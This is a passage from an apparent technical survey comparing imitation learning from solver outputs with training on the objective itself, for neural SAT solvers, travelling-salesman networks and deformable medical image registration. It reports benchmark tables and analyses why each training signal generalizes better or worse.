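| 3-SAT | 78.39 | 80.59 | 20.07 | 41.61 |
| Community Attachment | 0.27 | 89.34 | 0.00 | 70.83 |
| Popularity-Similarity | 39.18 | 88.79 | 3.64 | 71.03 |
| $k$-clique | 66.30 | 63.43 | 56.61 | some runs failed |
| $k$-dominating set | 69.61 | 98.85 | 52.09 | 96.18 |
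| $k$-vertex cover | 85.15 | 99.73 | 74.77 | 95.99 |

Imitation beat the clause loss on easy SR formulas and, narrowly, on easy $k$-clique formulas, where the smooth-logic loss did better than both at 88.34%. The result on easy SR formulas held for all seven networks in the benchmark, not just NeuroSAT. On medium SR formulas, the clause loss did better than imitation with all seven.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that objective training usually did better because most satisfiable formulas have several satisfying assignments, and imitation biases the network towards one of them. They expect this to do the most harm on formulas with the most solutions, such as the medium Community Attachment and Popularity-Similarity formulas. The way SR formulas are built fits this explanation, because a satisfiable SR formula differs by only one literal from a formula with no solution, and so is unlikely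 to have many solutions itself.

However, the benchmark reports the size and graph structure of its datasets but not the number of solutions, so it does not test the hypothesis directly. The dominating-set formulas are a possible counterexample. Their generator is designed to average one suitable set per graph, yet the clause loss still beat imitation by 29 points at the easy level. Ambiguity could still be the cause if the translation into logic allows several assignments for the same set. Network design also affects imitation, which solved less than 0.3% of easy Community Attachment formulas with every network that has a node for each literal, but 15% to 18% with networks that have one node per variable.

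### More formulas solved, or fewer clauses broken

Mojžíšek and colleagues' results show that the better training signal can depend on what one measures. They trained on SR formulas with up to 40 variables and tested on formulas with exactly 40, a setting they call SR40. A network with one node per variable and a simple recurrent update solved 68.8% of the satisfiable formulas when trained by imitation and 51.6% when trained on the clause loss. But the network trained on the clause loss left fewer clauses unsatisfied, an average of 0.91 per formula compared with 1.95 for imitation. These averages include unsatisfiable formulas, where at least one clause must fail.

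On satisfiable formulas alone, answers broke an average of 0.58 clauses after training on the clause loss and 0.80 after imitation. Solved formulas have no broken clauses, so the failed answers alone averaged about 1.2 and 2.6, respectively. Imitation solved more formulas, but its failed answers broke more clauses. The clause loss would therefore suit someone who only wants to satisfy as many clauses as possible.

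The result also depends on the network. With one node per literal, the clause loss solved slightly more formulas than imitation, 51.4% against 48.6%.

### Training on the nearest correct answer

One remedy keeps the solver but makes the label depend on the network's current guess. For each formula in a training batch, Mojžíšek and colleagues run RC2, a solver for maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT), the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. RC2 finds the satisfying assignment that differs from the guess in the fewest variables, which they use as the label. If the formula has no solution, RC2 finds the nearest assignment among those that satisfy the most clauses. In the two-variable example, a guess of (0.6, 0.4) would get the label (1,0) and a guess of (0.4, 0.6) would get (0,1), so training moves each guess toward the solution it is already closer to.

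The table compares this method with fixed labels when training used only satisfiable formulas. SR100 formulas have up to 100 variables in training and exactly 100 in testing, and the 3-SAT formulas are similar in size.

| Dataset | Solved with fixed labels | Solved with nearest labels |
|---|---|---|
| SR40 | 68.2% | 76.0% |
| SR100 | 47.4% | 59.6% |
| 3-SAT, 100 variables | 25.7% | 48.4% |

The gain was larger on SR100, whose training formulas have a median of 16 solutions, than on SR40, where the median is 7. Mojžíšek and colleagues take this as evidence that fixed labels do more harm when a formula has more solutions. The evidence is modest, because SR100 formulas are also larger and harder.

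When the SR40 training set included unsatisfiable formulas, nearest labels reduced the average number of broken clauses from 1.95 to 0.98. This is close to the 0.91 that the clause loss achieved with the same kind of network, and the share of satisfiable formulas solved was much higher, at 71.2%. Much of the clause loss's advantage in broken clauses therefore seems to come from allowing any solution, which imitation can also do if its labels are flexible.

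This flexibility requires more computation, because the solver has to run every time the network trains on a formula, not just once. For 3-SAT with unsatisfiable formulas included, the computation was so heavy that Mojžíšek and colleagues left the experiment out. They suggest computing solutions in advance or using an approximate solver.

Nandwani and colleagues had already tried a less demanding version on Sudoku, training the network on whichever of up to five stored solutions gave the lowest loss. It solved 76.93% of the puzzles that had more than one solution, compared with 13.65% for a network trained on one fixed solution per puzzle.

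Nandwani and colleagues also showed how this method can get stuck. Suppose a model has to assign 0 or 1 to points on a line. Five training examples at position 1 and one at position −2 require the answer 1, while four at position −1 accept either answer. Answering 1 everywhere would be correct, but if the model starts by answering 0 to the left of the origin, the correct answer nearest to its output at −1 is also 0, and training reinforces it. The boundary between the two answers settles at −0.55, and the model still gets the example at −2 wrong. To avoid this, they trained a second network to choose among the stored solutions, so that the model did not always train on the nearest one. This raised the share of ambiguous Sudoku puzzles solved to 81.73%.

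### Modelling the whole distribution of good answers

Exact ties are rare in the travelling salesman problem, because two tours through randomly placed cities almost never have the same length. But a student network often cannot identify the shortest of several good tours, and this uncertainty has much the same effect as conflicting labels. If the network scores each link separately, it may give high probabilities to links that come from different tours and do not fit together.

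A diffusion model can represent a choice between whole answers. During training, the network learns to recover the solver's answer, written as zeros and ones, from a copy with some entries flipped at random. To solve a new instance, it starts from pure noise and removes it over several steps. Different starting noise can lead to different answers.

The two-variable formula shows why this helps. Suppose both solutions are equally common as labels, and the program flips each variable with probability 0.2. If the corrupted assignment is (1,0), the original was (1,0) with probability $0.64/(0.64+0.04) \approx 0.94$, so the best prediction is about (0.94, 0.06). If the corrupted assignment is (1,1), both originals are equally likely and the best prediction is still (0.5, 0.5). The program then draws a new assignment from the prediction, and after a few steps this randomness is likely to produce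 an assignment that favours one solution. Later steps make the rest of the answer consistent with that solution.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Unify ML4TSP*, tested several ways of capturing how the links of a tour depend on each other. LKH supplied the training tours. The table shows the average optimality gap, in percent, when a greedy procedure turns each network's link probabilities into a tour without further search.

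| Training method | 50 cities | 100 cities | 500 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each link judged separately | 1.530 | 7.078 | 12.237 |
| Link probabilities normalised at each city | 0.674 | 2.721 | 8.496 |
| Diffusion, tours with a direction | 0.384 | 1.136 | 9.639 |
| Diffusion, tours without a direction | 0.076 | 0.186 | 6.695 |

The normalisation in the second row uses the fact that every city on a tour has exactly two links, so the probabilities of all links at a city should add up to two. This change takes no extra time. It did better than DIFUSCO, the original diffusion method, at 500 cities, but diffusion was clearly better at 50 and 100 cities.

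Diffusion takes about 0.4 seconds per 100-city problem, compared with 0.01 seconds for separate links, so part of its advantage could come from the extra computation. A comparison at similar running times partly rules this out. Separate links with a beam search, which builds 1,280 partial tours side by side, gave a gap of 0.673% in 2.3 seconds, while eight diffusion samples gave 0.011% in 2.5 seconds. However, a stronger search after the network can make up for much of this difference.

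Li, Ma and colleagues found the same order in a problem with a different structure, where the goal is to choose as many nodes in a graph as possible without choosing any two that are linked. The gap was 1.004% when the network made a separate prediction for each node, 0.907% with a form of normalisation, and 0.344% with diffusion.

For satisfiability, the case for diffusion is less clear. Mojžíšek and colleagues found that their diffusion model differs from their ordinary network only by periodically rounding its internal state to "true" or "false". When they divided about 300 rounds of message passing on 100-variable formulas in various ways, longer uninterrupted message passing helped more than additional diffusion steps. The model solved about 37% of the satisfiable formulas with 15 diffusion steps of 20 rounds each, and about 52% with 6 steps of 50 rounds.

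### Equivalent ways to write the same tour

Ambiguity can also come from the notation. A tour of $n$ cities can start at any city and run in either direction, so there are $2n$ ways to write it as a sequence, or 200 for a tour of 100 cities. If a student learns to build tours city by city, its training label is one of these sequences. The imitation loss then penalises the others unless the designers fix a rule for the starting city and direction.

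The last two rows of the table above show the effect of direction alone. DIFUSCO trained on tours with a direction, so the same tour had two labels. Li, Ma and colleagues replaced these with a single undirected label. This reduced the gap at 500 cities from 9.639% to 6.695% for one sample, and from 4.613% to 1.443% for the best of eight. The running time rose by a third for one sample and by half for eight.

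Objective training gives all $2n$ sequences the same score, so it does not penalise a network for choosing one over another. It can still benefit from the symmetry, because a network trained from only one starting city doesn't learn that the others lead to the same tour. POMO, which uses reinforcement learning from many starting cities at once, had a gap of 1.641% on 100-city problems, against 2.520% for an earlier network without this feature. Trying several starting cities only after training reduced the earlier network's gap to 2.110%, so more than half of POMO's improvement came from the change in training.

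## Generalization to larger instances: the travelling salesman problem

A network trained on small problems usually does worse on larger ones, and how much worse can depend on the training signal. In 2019, Joshi and colleagues compared two signals using the same 706,608-parameter network, which builds a tour city by city. One copy learned to imitate tours from the Concorde solver, and another trained by reinforcement learning on tour length. They trained one such pair at each of three problem sizes (20, 50 and 100 cities) and tested every network on all three.

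They also varied the decoding, the step that turns the network's probabilities into a tour. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next city. Sampling keeps the shortest of 1,280 tours, and beam search works with 1,280 partial tours at once. The table shows the average optimality gap, in percent, on 100-city problems.

| Cities in training | Decoding | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
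|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Greedy | 10.616 | 4.912 |
| 100 | Sampling | 1.259 | 2.688 |
| 100 | Beam search | 0.385 | 2.855 |
| 50 | Greedy | 9.721 | 5.312 |
| 50 | Sampling | 4.776 | 2.901 |
| 50 | Beam search | 1.807 | 2.847 |
| 20 | Greedy | 32.255 | 15.221 |
| 20 | Sampling | 43.151 | 25.357 |
| 20 | Beam search | 27.859 | 18.048 |

When tested on 100 cities after training on 100, imitation with beam search has a gap of 0.385%, against 2.855% for reinforcement learning. With training on 20 cities and greedy decoding, reinforcement learning does better, with a gap of 15.2% against 32.3% for imitation. Either change alone is enough to reverse the order. Reinforcement learning also does better with greedy decoding after training on 100 cities, and with beam search after training on 20. After training on 50 cities, imitation does better with beam search but worse with the other two decoding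 methods.

The networks also had trouble with problems smaller than those they were trained on. With greedy decoding on 20-city problems, the imitation network trained on 100 cities had a gap of 48.7% from the best tour, and the reinforcement learning network had a gap of 13.9%. Networks trained on 20 cities by either method came within 0.5% of the best tour, so the difficulty came from the change in size. Joshi and colleagues concluded that imitation overfits to the training size, while training on a reward leads to more general patterns. Reinforcement learning also did better on problems of 150 to 500 cities, although no network came close to optimal tours on the larger ones. Reinforcement learning still generalized better when Joshi and colleagues used a critic as the baseline, and when they replaced the encoder, the part of the network that turns the cities into lists of numbers.

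However, the two copies did not train on the same data. The imitation network went through a fixed set of one million solved problems 100 times, while the reinforcement learning network received 100 million new ones. This greater variety may have helped the reinforcement learning network on unfamiliar sizes, although the imitation network did too well with beam search on new 100-city problems to have simply memorized its training set.

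### Two more controlled comparisons

In a 2020 follow-up, Joshi and colleagues trained identical networks by imitation and by reinforcement learning on problems of 20 to 50 cities, then tested them on up to 200. Which method did better again depended on decoding. Reinforcement learning did better with greedy decoding, both within the training range and beyond it, while imitation did better with beam search or sampling.

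Their explanation is that the two signals spread probability differently. In their reinforcement learning setup, the baseline was the length of a greedy tour from a copy of the network, which encourages good greedy tours. The trained network gave nearly all the probability to one next city, even on problems outside the training range. Imitation with teacher forcing left more probability on other cities. This makes the most probable choice less reliable but gives beam search useful alternatives. The baseline is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2019 results looked similar with a critic.

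The follow-up also supports the concern about training data. When Joshi and colleagues trained larger networks for longer, the networks trained by imitation stopped improving as they repeated the same 1.28 million solved problems, while those trained by reinforcement learning kept improving on both 50-city and 100-city problems. The comparison used greedy decoding, which favours reinforcement learning, but that doesn't explain why only the imitation-trained networks levelled off.

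Gaile, Draguns and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Training for Neural TSP Solver*, compared two networks that differ only in the loss. Both score every link at once, so neither needs reinforcement learning. The first imitates a solver's tours. The second minimizes a relaxation of the problem itself. Let $c_{ij}$ be the distance from city $i$ to city $j$, and $x_{ij}$ the network's probability that the tour goes directly from $i$ to $j$. The loss is

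$$5\sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij}x_{ij} + \sum_j \Big(1 - \sum_i x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \sum_i \Big(1 - \sum_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \sum_{Q} \big(1 - \mathrm{cut}(Q)\big)^2.$$

The first sum is the expected length. The next two penalize any city that the tour does not enter once and leave once. In the last, $\mathrm{cut}(Q)$ is the total probability of the links leading out of a group of cities $Q$. If this is below 1, the group may form a closed loop of its own. There are too many groups to check them all, so the program searches for the ones most likely to have a cut below 1.

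On ordinary problems with cities in the plane, imitation had a smaller gap than the relaxed objective, at 0.2% against 1.3% for 20 cities and 4.9% against 11.4% for 50. Gaile and colleagues also tested asymmetric problems, in which the distance from A to B is a random number unrelated to the distance from B to A. On these, imitation had a slightly smaller gap at 20 cities (17.6% against 20.6%) but a much larger one at 50 (83.4% against 32.7%).

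Gaile and colleagues tested the networks only on the sizes used in training, so the experiment shows nothing about larger instances. However, training on the objective beat imitation by a wide margin even without a change in size. One possible reason is that the best tour is harder to predict when distances are random, so imitation spreads probability over links that don't fit together in one tour. They did not test this explanation. They also give two figures for the number of solved training problems, 1.28 million and 12.8 million, so it is unclear whether the imitation network was trained on each problem once or ten times.

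Gaile and colleagues also report a result that bears on Amos's hypothesis that objective training works best where a gradient-based solver would also succeed. Minimizing the relaxed loss separately for each 50-city problem in the plane left a gap of 16.6%. The network trained on the same loss reached 11.4% and was thousands of times faster. Training on many problems evidently helped the network avoid some of the local optima that trap a search on one problem.

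### Compounding errors

A common explanation for the weakness of imitation is that errors compound once a mistake leads the student to states that are not on the solver's tours.

This argument has a precise form. Suppose a tour takes $T$ steps, each bad step costs at most 1 unit, and the student makes a mistake with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in any state that the solver would reach. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is bad too. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs up to $T - t + 1$ units, so the expected extra cost is at most

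$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ in 2010. A year later, with Geoffrey Gordon, they introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation). In each round, the student acts, an expert gives the right decision for each state the student reaches, and these examples are added to the training set for the next round. If the student's error rate in the states it reaches is at most $\varepsilon$, and one mistake adds at most $u$ to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, then the student's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most about $uT\varepsilon$.

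The table compares the two bounds for an error rate of one in a thousand, with $u = 1$.

| Steps | Trained on the solver's states, $T^2\varepsilon$ | Trained on its own states, $uT\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.5 |

Going from 20 to 100 steps multiplies the first bound by 25 and the second by 5. Reinforcement learning also trains the network on states it reaches itself, so by the same reasoning it should do better on long tours, although the second bound doesn't formally apply to it.

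The effect of beam search fits this account. Beam search keeps many partial tours, so it can drop one that starts badly. At 100 cities, replacing greedy decoding with beam search cut the imitation network's gap from 10.6% to 0.4%, but the reinforcement learning network's gap only from 4.9% to 2.9%.

Other results fit the compounding explanation less well. A 20-city tour has fewer steps than a 100-city tour, so errors have less room to compound, yet the imitation network trained on 100 cities did much worse on 20. When networks were tested at their training size with greedy decoding, the imitation gap was about 1.1 times the reinforcement learning gap at 20 cities and 2.2 times at 50, as compounding would suggest, but it was still 2.2 times at 100. Networks that score all links at once make no earlier choices that could distort their scores, yet the 2020 follow-up found that they generalize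 worse to larger problems than networks that build a tour step by step.

The bounds also describe a worst case that actual tours may not come near. After a mistake, the network still has an ordinary problem to solve, which is to find a short path through the remaining cities and back to the start. A typical mistake skips one city, and the tour has to return for it later. The detour can be long, but it doesn't make every later step bad.

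A direct test for compounding errors would add a third network trained with DAgger, using Concorde as the expert. If this network matched reinforcement learning on larger problems, the choice of training states would be the likely cause of the gap. If it did no better than ordinary imitation, the gap would have some other cause. The experiments above did not include such a network, so they can't separate compounding errors from the effects of training variety and how each network spreads its probabilities.

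### A benchmark in which imitation leads

Later work is more favourable to imitation. Li, Ma and colleagues combined many networks with many search methods in the ML4TSPBench benchmark, and found supervised methods "significantly ahead" of those trained without solver tours. The table gives the smallest gap for each kind of training, with the time per problem. The benchmark has no LKH result at 1,000 cities, so that result comes from *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026).

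| | 100 cities | 500 cities | 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network trained by imitation | 0.001% (0.4 s) | 0.142% (55 s) | 0.603% (55 s) |
| Best network trained on the objective | 0.123% (1.5 s) | 3.742% (0.5 s) | Not tested |
| LKH | 0.000% (1.6 s) | 0.014% (26 s) | 0.036% (0.4 s) |

All three imitation results use Monte Carlo tree search after the network. The search starts from a complete tour and repeatedly exchanges several links at once, guided by the network's scores. At 500 cities, running this search from 50 random starting tours gave a gap of 0.3% with link scores from imitation and 6.7% with link scores from reinforcement learning. With greedy decoding and no search, the gaps were 12.2% and 18.5%. Imitation therefore did better with or without the search, although the two kinds of network also differ in design.

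The ranking changes for networks that build a tour step by step. At 100 cities with greedy decoding, POMO had a gap of 1.6%, compared with 7.1% for plain link scoring trained by imitation. ML4TSPBench contains no step-by-step network trained by imitation, so it can't repeat the 2019 comparison. It also contains no step-by-step reinforcement learning network at 500 cities, a size that Li, Ma and colleagues say is difficult because rewards are sparse and training is unstable.

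The networks tested on 100 and 500 cities had trained on instances of the same size. Their results show that imitation works well when a solver can supply tours of that size, but not that it generalizes better than training directly on the objective. Only the networks tested on 1,000 cities had to generalize, since they had trained on 500, and all of them learned by imitation, so there is no directly trained network to compare them with.

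Comparisons with LKH also depend on its settings. In ML4TSPBench, LKH had a gap of 0.322% at 500 cities after 0.7 seconds. Davidovitch and colleagues got 0.118% from a single trial that took less than 0.1 seconds per problem. A network that beats 0.322% may still be worse and slower than LKH with better settings.

### Imitation networks designed for larger problems

Two networks from 2023, BQ-NCO and LEHD, learn by imitation but generalize much better than earlier ones. The 2019 network runs its large encoder once, on the complete problem, and then uses a small decoder to choose every city. BQ-NCO and LEHD repeat most of their computation at each step, using only the current city, the starting city and the cities still to visit. The best way to finish the tour depends only on these cities, not on the order of the earlier visits.

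This design probably helps generalization in two ways. A solved 100-city problem also contains solved problems with 99 cities left, 98 left and so on, so the network trains on many sizes. After a mistake, the remaining cities still form a problem of the same kind, rather than a state that makes sense only as part of one long tour. The drawback is that the heavy computation at every step is slow and needs a lot of memory on large problems.

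Davidovitch and colleagues tested these networks and several others on larger problems. The table gives the gap in percent. The networks were trained on 100-city problems, except INViT, for which they used the released model trained on the size closest to the test size.

| Network | Training signal | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BQ-NCO | Imitation | 1.19 | 2.29 | 24.00 |
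| LEHD | Imitation | 1.53 | 3.12 | 27.34 |
| DIFUSCO | Imitation | 3.27 | 4.19 | 6.75 |
| MaskCO | Imitation | 3.99 | 8.10 | 362.30 |
| INViT | Reinforcement learning | 4.38 | 5.10 | 6.61 |

BQ-NCO and LEHD did better than INViT on problems of up to 1,000 cities, ten times the training size, even with greedy decoding, so imitation does not always fail on larger problems. At 10,000 cities, INViT did better than both. BQ-NCO's gap was 24%, about what *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* reports at that size for always going to the nearest unvisited city.

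The survey found a similar reversal on 228 benchmark problems, many of them taken from maps or circuit designs. Below 1,000 cities, the average gap was 5.0% for BQ-NCO, 4.9% for LEHD and 5.9% for L2R, the best of the reinforcement learning networks. Above 10,000 cities, the gaps were 52.0%, 49.4% and 8.5%. These averages understate how far the two imitation networks fall behind, because they cover only the problems that each network solved. L2R solved all 50 of the largest problems, while LEHD solved 11 and BQ-NCO solved 4.

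The methods differ in design as well as in training signal. At each step, L2R and INViT narrow their choice to mostly nearby cities, since good tours mainly use short links. This keeps each choice similar as the problem grows. The two diffusion models in the table, DIFUSCO and MaskCO, both learn by imitation, so their results show how much such design choices matter. DIFUSCO passes messages only between neighbouring cities, and its gap at 10,000 cities was 6.75%, close to INViT's. MaskCO uses a transformer that relates every city to every other, and its gap was 362%.

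The 2020 follow-up shows a similar effect on a smaller scale, in imitation networks that differ only in how a node combines its neighbours' messages. Adding, averaging and taking the maximum worked equally well within the training range of 20 to 50 cities. On larger problems, the network that added messages did worse than one with no messages, because the sum grows with the number of neighbours and produces values that never occurred in training.

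### Training at the larger size

Another advantage of objective training is that it can continue at problem sizes where producing solved examples takes a lot of computation. Davidovitch and colleagues' network, ResizeCO, first imitates LKH's tours on 100 cities, then trains by reinforcement learning on problems of the size it will be tested on. At 1,000 cities its gap was 0.81%, compared with 3.23% without reinforcement learning and 2.67% without imitation.

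The second stage trains the network on instances of the test size, so this result doesn't show that a network trained on tour length generalizes better to unfamiliar sizes. The network's encoder, which emphasizes nearby cities, also contributed. With a standard transformer encoder, the gap was 2.42%, so the new encoder reduced the gap about two thirds as much as the reinforcement learning stage did. At 500 cities the new encoder mattered much less, lowering the gap from 0.52% to 0.33%, while reinforcement learning lowered it from 2.71% to 0.33%.

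ResizeCO beat every other network in the comparison on problems of up to 1,000 cities, but it did not beat LKH when LKH had a little more time. At 10,000 cities, ResizeCO took 43 seconds for the whole test set of 16 problems, and its tours were 4.03% longer than the reference tours. A single trial of LKH took 5.6 minutes and produced tours 0.085% longer.

### Changes in layout

The layout of the cities can also differ from the training set. Most of these networks train on cities scattered evenly over a square, whereas real cities form clusters or lie along roads and coasts. *MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took networks trained on evenly scattered cities and tested them on nine other layouts, always with 100 cities. Averaged over all ten layouts, the gap was 1.71% for LEHD, which learns by imitation, and 1.70% for POMO, which uses reinforcement learning.

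The average gaps were equal, but the gaps on individual layouts differed widely, and neither training signal made a network robust to every layout. LEHD had a smaller gap than POMO on clustered cities (1.62% versus 3.89%) but a larger one on cities arranged in stripes (5.03% versus 2.99%).

Changing the network helped more. Yi and colleagues replaced POMO's normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network, with a learned mixture of three kinds of rescaling. They still trained with reinforcement learning on evenly scattered cities, and the average gap fell to 0.87%. The two versions of POMO thus differed far more than POMO and LEHD did on average.

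### When each signal generalizes better

Poor labels probably didn't cause these differences. The 2019 imitation networks learned from Concorde's optimal tours, and LKH's tours at 100 cities are optimal or within a few thousandths of a percent. Such small errors can't explain gaps of 10% or 30%. At 10,000 cities, the obstacle is the time needed to compute labels. Davidovitch and colleagues used long LKH runs as references for 16 test problems, and those runs took 8.8 hours.

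In the 2020 follow-up, imitation networks trained on problems of 20 to 50 cities worked well throughout that range, but did no better on larger problems than those trained on 50 cities alone. Of the imitation networks compared across training sizes, only the one trained on 100 cities beat a simple hand-written insertion rule on 200-city problems.

Imitation is therefore the better choice when a solver can label problems close in size to those the network will face, especially if there is time for a search afterwards. With a design like BQ-NCO's, those problems can be up to about ten times the training size. For much larger problems, the evidence favours training on tour length, partly because the network can then train on problems that large. A design that concentrates on nearby cities seems to matter at least as much, as DIFUSCO's results show.

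The evidence that a reward alone leads to more general rules is weaker. It comes mainly from one family of step-by-step networks and from comparisons in which reinforcement learning also had more varied training problems. A better test would train BQ-NCO or LEHD in three ways on the same new problems: on the solver's states, on the network's own states with the solver's decisions as labels, and on tour length.

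## Image registration: copied deformations against image similarity

The solvers in the travelling salesman experiments produced optimal or nearly optimal tours, but registration solvers such as ANTs don't guarantee solutions that good. A network that copies ANTs perfectly also copies its mistakes, while one trained on image similarity could in principle do better. The earliest registration networks nevertheless learned from solvers.

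### Networks that copied a solver

Yang, Kwitt and colleagues (2017), in *Quicksilver*, trained a network to copy a solver for a method called large deformation diffeomorphic metric mapping (LDDMM). The method treats registration as a flow that carries each point of the moving image to its final position. A starting momentum $m_0$, with one vector per point, determines the whole flow, so the solver only has to search for the momentum that minimizes

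$$E(m_0) = \langle m_0, K m_0 \rangle + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\|I_m \circ \varphi - I_f\|^2,$$

where $\varphi$ is the resulting deformation, $K$ is a smoothing operator and $\sigma$ sets the balance between the terms. The first term is the cost of the movement and the second is the remaining difference in brightness. For an image with 128 points along each side, this search took about 10 minutes on a graphics processor.

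The student received small cubes cut from the same place in both images and predicted the solver's momentum for each cube. Inside a region of uniform brightness, a cube contains no information about the displacement, but the student can still predict the momentum because the solver's momentum there is always zero. On 50 test scans, the median distance from the solver's deformation was 0.14 mm when the student predicted momentum and 0.28 mm when it predicted displacements.

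Yang and colleagues then added a second network, which uses the misalignment left by the first to correct the momentum. They trained both on scans from OASIS, a public collection of brain images, and tested them on all pairs of scans within each of four other brain datasets. The table shows the median target overlap, the share of each anatomical region in the fixed image that the matching region of the warped image covers. It also shows the average energy $E$, which the solver is designed to minimize.

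| Dataset | Overlap: solver | Overlap: one network | Overlap: two networks | Energy: solver | Energy: one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPBA40 | 0.702 | 0.696 | 0.702 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| IBSR18 | 0.537 | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.037 | 0.058 |
| CUMC12 | 0.536 | 0.515 | 0.526 | 0.044 | 0.071 |
| MGH10 | 0.563 | 0.549 | 0.559 | 0.039 | 0.062 |

With both networks, the student came within 0.01 of its solver on every dataset, although it had not trained on any of them. Yang and colleagues first aligned all scans roughly to one template and equalized their brightness. This probably helped, because it removes some of the differences between datasets.

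Other groups copied deformations in other forms. Also in 2017, Xiaohuan Cao and others trained a network to predict the displacements of selected points. *BIRNet* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, 2018) describes this work and adds that all such networks of the time required researchers to spend time building reference deformations.

### Why researchers turned to image similarity

Researchers made this change partly because labels were laborious to produce and partly because of concerns about their quality. Krebs, Delingette and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Probabilistic Model for Diffeomorphic Registration*, argue that a student's performance is limited either by the solver that supplied its labels or, if the labels come from simulated deformations, by the realism of the simulation. Shan, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised End-to-end Learning for Deformable Medical Image Registration*,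 decided against using solvers' results as labels because they considered the solvers inaccurate and thought no single one suited all medical images. They instead trained on the difference in brightness between two-dimensional images. Adding more unlabelled scans improved the results by about 10%.

*VoxelMorph* (Balakrishnan, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) adds that a solver's deformations can restrict the kinds of deformation a student learns. Two earlier networks had trained on image similarity but were demonstrated only on two-dimensional slices or small three-dimensional regions, while VoxelMorph registers whole brain scans.

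Balakrishnan and colleagues trained VoxelMorph on 3,231 scans from several public datasets and tested it by aligning 250 others to a standard brain. VoxelMorph's Dice score was 0.753, compared with 0.749 for ANTs and 0.755 for NiftyReg. On an ordinary processor, it took 57 seconds per scan, while ANTs took two and a half hours and NiftyReg took 39 minutes. Training on only 100 scans gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them.

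Registering one person's brain to another's was harder, because both images vary. The original network scored 0.737, below ANTs at 0.761, but a version with twice as many features per layer scored 0.763.

The switch to similarity training lost one advantage of imitation. Mansilla, Milone and Ferrante (2020), in *Learning Deformable Registration of Medical Images with Anatomical Constraints*, point out that imitation needs no measure of image similarity, so it also works for pairs of images in which the same tissue looks different. Similarity training needs a suitable measure for such pairs, or a way around the problem. Yang and colleagues had used this advantage with T1 and T2 brain scans, two common types that show the same tissue at different brightness. They ran the solver on pairs of T1 scans, where brightness is easy to compare, then trained the student to predict the same momentum from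 one person's T1 scan and the other's T2 scan.

### Training on both signals

Fan and colleagues trained one network, BIRNet, on the sum of the two losses:

$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{reg}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{sim}}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{reg}}$ is the squared distance from a solver's deformation and $\ell_{\text{sim}}$ is the squared difference in brightness. The weight on imitation was 0.8 for the first five passes through the training data and 0.5 for the last five. Imitation was meant to bring the network quickly to a reasonable, smooth deformation, and similarity was then meant to correct the solver's errors. The labels came from two solvers, Demons and SyN (the main algorithm in ANTs).

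Fan and colleagues trained the network on 30 brain scans and tested it on nine others, registering every scan to the same template. The table gives the average Dice score, in percent, over 54 brain regions.

| Method | Dice score |
|---|---|
| Demons | 67.3 |
| SyN | 68.1 |
| Network trained by imitation alone | 66.7 |
| Network trained on both signals | 69.2 |

The network trained only to copy the solvers' deformations did slightly worse than both solvers, and the network trained on both imitation and image similarity did slightly better. The second network also matched brightness better than the solvers' deformations did, which was possible because those deformations were not optimal. However, Fan and colleagues did not train the network on similarity alone, so their results show that adding similarity helped a network trained by imitation, but not that adding imitation helped a network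 trained on similarity. The test was also small, with nine scans from one dataset.

French, Maso Talou and colleagues (2023), in *Diffeomorphic Multi-Resolution Deep Learning Registration for Applications in Breast MRI*, compared two training signals on the same networks, neither of which involved a solver. They deformed one volunteer's breast scan in 1,000 random ways. Because they knew the exact deformations, they could train on those as well as on image similarity. With similarity training, their new network had a deformation error of 0.021 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels), compared with 0.042 for an older design. The average displacement was 9.56 mm and a voxel was about 1 mm wide, so training on similarity alone recovered the deformations closely.

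The matching numbers for training on the exact answers appear only in a chart, but according to the text, the new network was only slightly better than the older one with that kind of training. The test also favors image similarity because both images showed the same tissue, so a deformation that matched them exactly was certain to exist. That is not true of two different people's brains. For a real pair of scans, taken with the volunteer's arms up and then down, nobody knew the true deformation, so French and colleagues could train only on similarity.

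### Similarity training against well-tuned solvers

VoxelMorph's results suggested that a network trained on similarity could match classical tools, and some later papers reported large improvements over them. Jena and colleagues tested these claims on OASIS, with 364 scans for training and 50 for validation. They compared five networks with five solvers on the Dice score over 35 brain structures. Four of the networks trained on the similarity of real scans, and the fifth, SynthMorph, trained on artificial images. The solvers ran with their recommended settings until they converged.

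The best solver, Greedy, and the best network, TransMorph, did not differ significantly (p = 0.161). In most of the other pairings, the solver was significantly better. There was therefore no evidence that training on hundreds of scans had made a network more accurate than a solver that starts from scratch on each pair, although this does not prove that Greedy and TransMorph are equally good.

The networks did no better on their training scans than on new ones. Overfitting therefore can't explain why they failed to beat the solvers, and more scans of the same kind would probably not have helped much. Consistent with this, VoxelMorph was about as accurate after training on 100 scans as after training on 3,231.

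According to Jena and colleagues, this result occurs because the solver and the network follow the same gradient of the objective. Using that gradient to update shared parameters lets the network apply what it learns from some image pairs to others, but it adds no information about the boundaries between anatomical regions.

Two methods that follow the same gradient can still end in different local optima. On 50-city tours, Gaile and colleagues' network found better answers than a separate gradient search on each problem. A network may be less likely to beat a registration solver this way, because these solvers usually align coarse versions of the images before finer ones, which makes the search more stable.

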